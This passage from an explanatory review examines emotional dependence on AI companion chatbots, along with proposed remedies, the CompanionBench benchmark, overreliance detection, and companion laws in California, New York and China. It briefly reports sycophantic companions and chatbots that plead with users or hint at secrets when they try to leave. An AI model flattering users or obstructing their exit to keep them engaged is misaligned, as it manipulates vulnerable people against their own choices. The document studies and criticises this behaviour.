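Offering other viewpoints may have smaller drawbacks. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, people were slightly less inclined to seek advice from the neutral AI than from the sycophantic one, although both had the same instructions on tone. Users also tend to prefer the sycophantic version, so if only one company makes this change, it may lose some users to a competitor.

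### Pointing users to people they know

A chatbot could encourage users to talk to other people, for example by asking someone who is worried about her job whether her sister knows. This seems the most direct remedy if the problem is that chatbots displace human contact, but there is little evidence on whether it works. The closest evidence is the experiment in which people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it. That suggests chatbots can encourage people to talk to others, at least when the user already has a particular conversation in mind.

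A referral can also go badly. Nguyen and colleagues describe a user, P11, who confided in a Character.AI or Replika companion called Lexa about her family. When Lexa encouraged her to see a therapist, she answered that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. She also took Lexa's advice to talk to other people about her problems, and said it helped. Her reactions probably differed because she had friends but no money for therapy. A chatbot that asks who is available to help before making a suggestion might avoid some of this harm.

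### Reminders that the companion is not human

Several researchers and lawmakers want chatbots to keep reminding users that they are talking to a machine. Hwang and colleagues recommend constant reminders, and an opinion article in Undark (2025) calls for frequent ones during emotional conversations. Supporters hope that users will become less attached if they remember that the chatbot can't care about them.

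Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot could fail or even do harm, in an opinion paper summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*. They point out that companion users already know this and become attached anyway. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) support this point in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. They analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about teenagers' use of companions and found that knowing the AI was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or a sense of obligation.

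Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think reminders that a chatbot isn't human could increase attachment. People confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes people feel closer. A reminder might therefore encourage them to confide more. It could also distress isolated users whose only source of support is the chatbot. The researchers fear that, in the worst case, reminders could add to suicidal thoughts in users who long to join a companion they can never meet.

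There is some tension in this argument. If users already know that the chatbot isn't human, a reminder might do little good or harm. It would hurt them only if it brought to mind something they had put aside, which is plausible. A widow knows that her husband is dead, but a message every three hours saying so would still upset her. But a reminder vivid enough to hurt might also loosen the user's attachment, as supporters of reminders hope.

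The closest experiment tested persuasion on policy issues. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some people saw a label before a chat saying that they would be talking to an AI, and others also learned that it would try to persuade them. Of the 509 people who saw neither message, 98% still knew that they had talked to a chatbot, so the label gave people almost no new information. Almost 30% of this group also falsely remembered seeing a label. Telling people that the chatbot would try to persuade them did reduce persuasion. Companion users might likewise benefit more from information they don't already have, such as that the company earns more when they stay longer.

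The experiment did not involve companions or measure loneliness, so it can't show whether reminders hurt isolated people. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to study the wording and timing of reminders, according to Michigan State University (2026). A useful trial would randomly assign existing companion users to get reminders or not, then measure their distress that evening and their attachment a month later.

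### Time limits and breaks

Yuan and colleagues suggest that apps pause a conversation after a certain time and prompt more breaks when someone's use escalates. They also propose charts showing people how much they rely on the AI for emotional support. They have not tested any of these ideas.

Limits on session length may miss the people who need them. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* suggests that how often young adults use chatbots, and how their use has changed, are better signs of dependence than session length. Someone who opens an app 40 times a day for five minutes spends more than three hours on it, but would never see a notice that appears after three hours of continuous use. The same notice would appear several times for a writer who spends a whole Sunday on a role-play story.

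### Updates and endings

Companies sometimes change or end users' relationships with AI companions for reasons other than reducing dependence. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users' Reddit posts became sadder, and more users wrote as if they had lost someone. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports a similar but milder reaction when OpenAI moved ChatGPT to GPT-5. When the Soulmate app shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

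*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion during a period of isolation. After an update made it cooler and more distant, the user felt rejected and manipulated, and stopped using it. The update ended this person's reliance on the chatbot, but in a way that felt like a bereavement. The findings on formal chatbots may not apply to existing users whose warm companion turns cold, because people in Kirk and colleagues' trial talked to a cool version from the start.

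Hwang and colleagues recommend building in "pathways for safe withdrawal". A company could announce a change weeks ahead, lower the chatbot's warmth in small steps and let people keep their old conversations. This seems kinder than a sudden change, but it is only a proposal, and a slow ending might prolong users' distress.

### Testing companions with simulated users

Developers who want to fix these problems need to measure them. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 language models as companions for 500 invented people, in Chinese and English. Another model, trained on real users' messages, played each person for 20 turns.

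Each invented person has private thoughts in three layers, and the simulator reveals a deeper layer only when the companion's replies show understanding. One woman begins by saying she is terrified of getting married. If the companion answers that marriage must look like giving up her say in her own life, she admits that losing control is her biggest fear. If it instead calls her "sweetheart", assures her that she will be very happy and asks whether she has talked to her fiancé, the reply sounds warmer but shows less understanding, and she says only "mm" and reveals nothing more.

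Three language models also scored the companions from 1 to 10 on ten skills. Companions were good at boundaries and safety, where even the weakest scored 7.56. The weakest skills, even among the best models, were helping people manage their emotions and challenging them at the right moment. Liu and colleagues conclude that the most common failure is offering warmth in place of substance, such as empty encouragement. Models specialised for role-play ranked near the bottom.

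GPT-4o, whose removal from ChatGPT led many users to protest, came second from last in both languages. The tested version may have differed from the one those users knew, but the result suggests that people can become very attached to a companion that does badly on this kind of test.

Some of the result is built into the benchmark, because its designers decided in advance that hasty reassurance should make people close up. Real users might like being called "sweetheart". Liu and colleagues did not compare the companions with human counsellors, and the benchmark doesn't measure dependence. Confiding tends to make people feel closer, so a companion that people confide in more deeply could make them more dependent. Once other skills were taken into account, people confided less in companions that were better at challenging them.

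### Looking for overreliance in real conversations

Nguyen and colleagues looked for warning signs in chats donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. Their taxonomy separates 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, such as deferring to the AI's judgement about a relationship, from 35 kinds of resulting harm, such as distress or lost confidence.

Excluding pure role-play, 63.2% of the 114 conversations contained at least one of the 14 behaviours, and 10.5% contained a harm linked to the AI. The first figure includes mild behaviour. Treating the AI as a genuine companion, the behaviour found in the most conversations, included asking a character about its life as a spy. The clearest signs of trouble were rare. Users expressed no need to talk to other people in five conversations, and returned compulsively in one. Just five conversations contained 61% of the messages that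 showed any of the behaviours.

The lists of behaviours and harms also overlap. Emotional dependence on the AI is on the first and "dependency" is on the second, so the researchers were bound to find them together.

Open-source language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours reasonably well. They completely missed the other two, compulsive returns and the lack of need for other people, which had too few examples. Detection was easier in the test than it would be in practice, because a fifth of the messages in each test set showed the behaviour.

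A detector that found 90% of the messages in which users claim that only the AI can meet their needs, and was right in 90% of its alarms on such a test set, would wrongly flag 2.5% of other messages. Only 16 of the 12,726 user messages in the study contained such a claim, so the detector would find about 14 of them and raise nearly 320 false alarms. A company that interrupted the user after every alarm would mostly interrupt the wrong people. Nguyen and colleagues sensibly recommend that companies respond to repeated patterns instead of single messages.

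### Company measures and laws

Character.AI took one of the most drastic steps in late 2025, when it banned open-ended chat for under-18s. It had faced lawsuits over harm to young people, including one by the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after becoming attached to one of its characters. The ban removes benefits as well as risks. In posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, users described comfort and practice at relationships, along with dependence and disruption to schoolwork.

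California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), became law in October 2025. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. They must also tell users that the chatbot is artificial, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours of continuing use to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

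California's companion chatbot law does not explain how to apply its "reasonable person" test, and Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) suggests that companies disclose anyway as a precaution. Shi and colleagues want the law to clearly cover general assistants such as ChatGPT, since these provide most of the emotional support people get from AI.

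Lawmakers narrowed SB 243 considerably before passing it. According to the California Legislature's analysis, an earlier version required reminders every three hours for all users and had a clause against encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The final version has no such clause, although the farewell experiments support one better than they support reminders. The law does little about dependence in adults who know they are talking to an AI.

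New York's law on AI companion models took effect on 5 November 2025, according to *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026). It requires regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo criticise this law, among others.

China's interim measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, as Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) reports. They cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, but not work assistants or customer service. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or design a service to replace real social interaction. When users ask to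 leave, the service must stop promptly.

Fines for serious violations or a refusal to correct them run from about $1,500 to $15,000, and up to about $30,000 if someone's life or health is harmed. These are small sums for a large company, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which is a much bigger threat.

The evidence for these duties varies a great deal:

| Duty | Where it applies | Evidence |
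|---|---|---|
| Tell users that the chatbot is an AI | California (if they would be misled, and for known minors), New York, China | Nearly everyone in the persuasion experiment already knew, and people become attached anyway |
| Remind users how long they have been chatting, or to take a break | California (known minors, every three hours), China (users who show signs of dependence, every two hours) | Proposals only; frequency of use may be a better warning sign |
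| Let users leave without obstruction | China | Randomised experiments, but on time spent in one session |
| Avoid excessive catering and inducing dependence | China | Trials lasting three or four weeks found small average effects of sycophancy and relationship-seeking |
| Give notice before closing a service | China | Users' accounts of grief after sudden changes |
| Offer no virtual partners or relatives to minors | China | Teenagers' accounts of both benefits and harms |

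The ban on inducing dependence addresses the problem most directly but is the hardest to apply. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment peaked at a fairly modest level of friendliness, so a regulator would have to decide whether that level counts as inducing dependence. Checking whether an app lets people leave is much easier, and De Freitas and colleagues did it with 200 scripted goodbyes per app.

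### Should adults be free to choose?

Some adults know exactly what an AI companion is and want one anyway. Nguyen and colleagues accept that attachment to an AI, even love, can be meaningful without harming a person's well-being or autonomy. People are free to spend every evening alone with a television or stay with a partner their friends dislike. The average harms found so far are small, so it is hard to justify making these adults read a reminder every few hours that their companion isn't real.

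This objection is strong against compulsory reminders and time limits for adults, especially since nobody has shown that they work, but it is much weaker against rules on how chatbots respond when users leave. A user who says goodbye has already chosen to go, and a chatbot's pleas or hints about a secret work against that choice. Someone who cares about adults' freedom to have AI companions should probably also want them to be free to leave, and to get fair warning before a company changes the companion's personality.

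When people come to want a companion more while enjoying it less, their preferences are harder to interpret. A month after starting, a user may still choose the chatbot every evening and even say she would miss it. If she enjoys it less than she did, her continued use is weaker evidence that the companion is good for her, though that doesn't give anyone else the right to take it away. Companies that measure success by how often people return will still count her as a satisfied customer.
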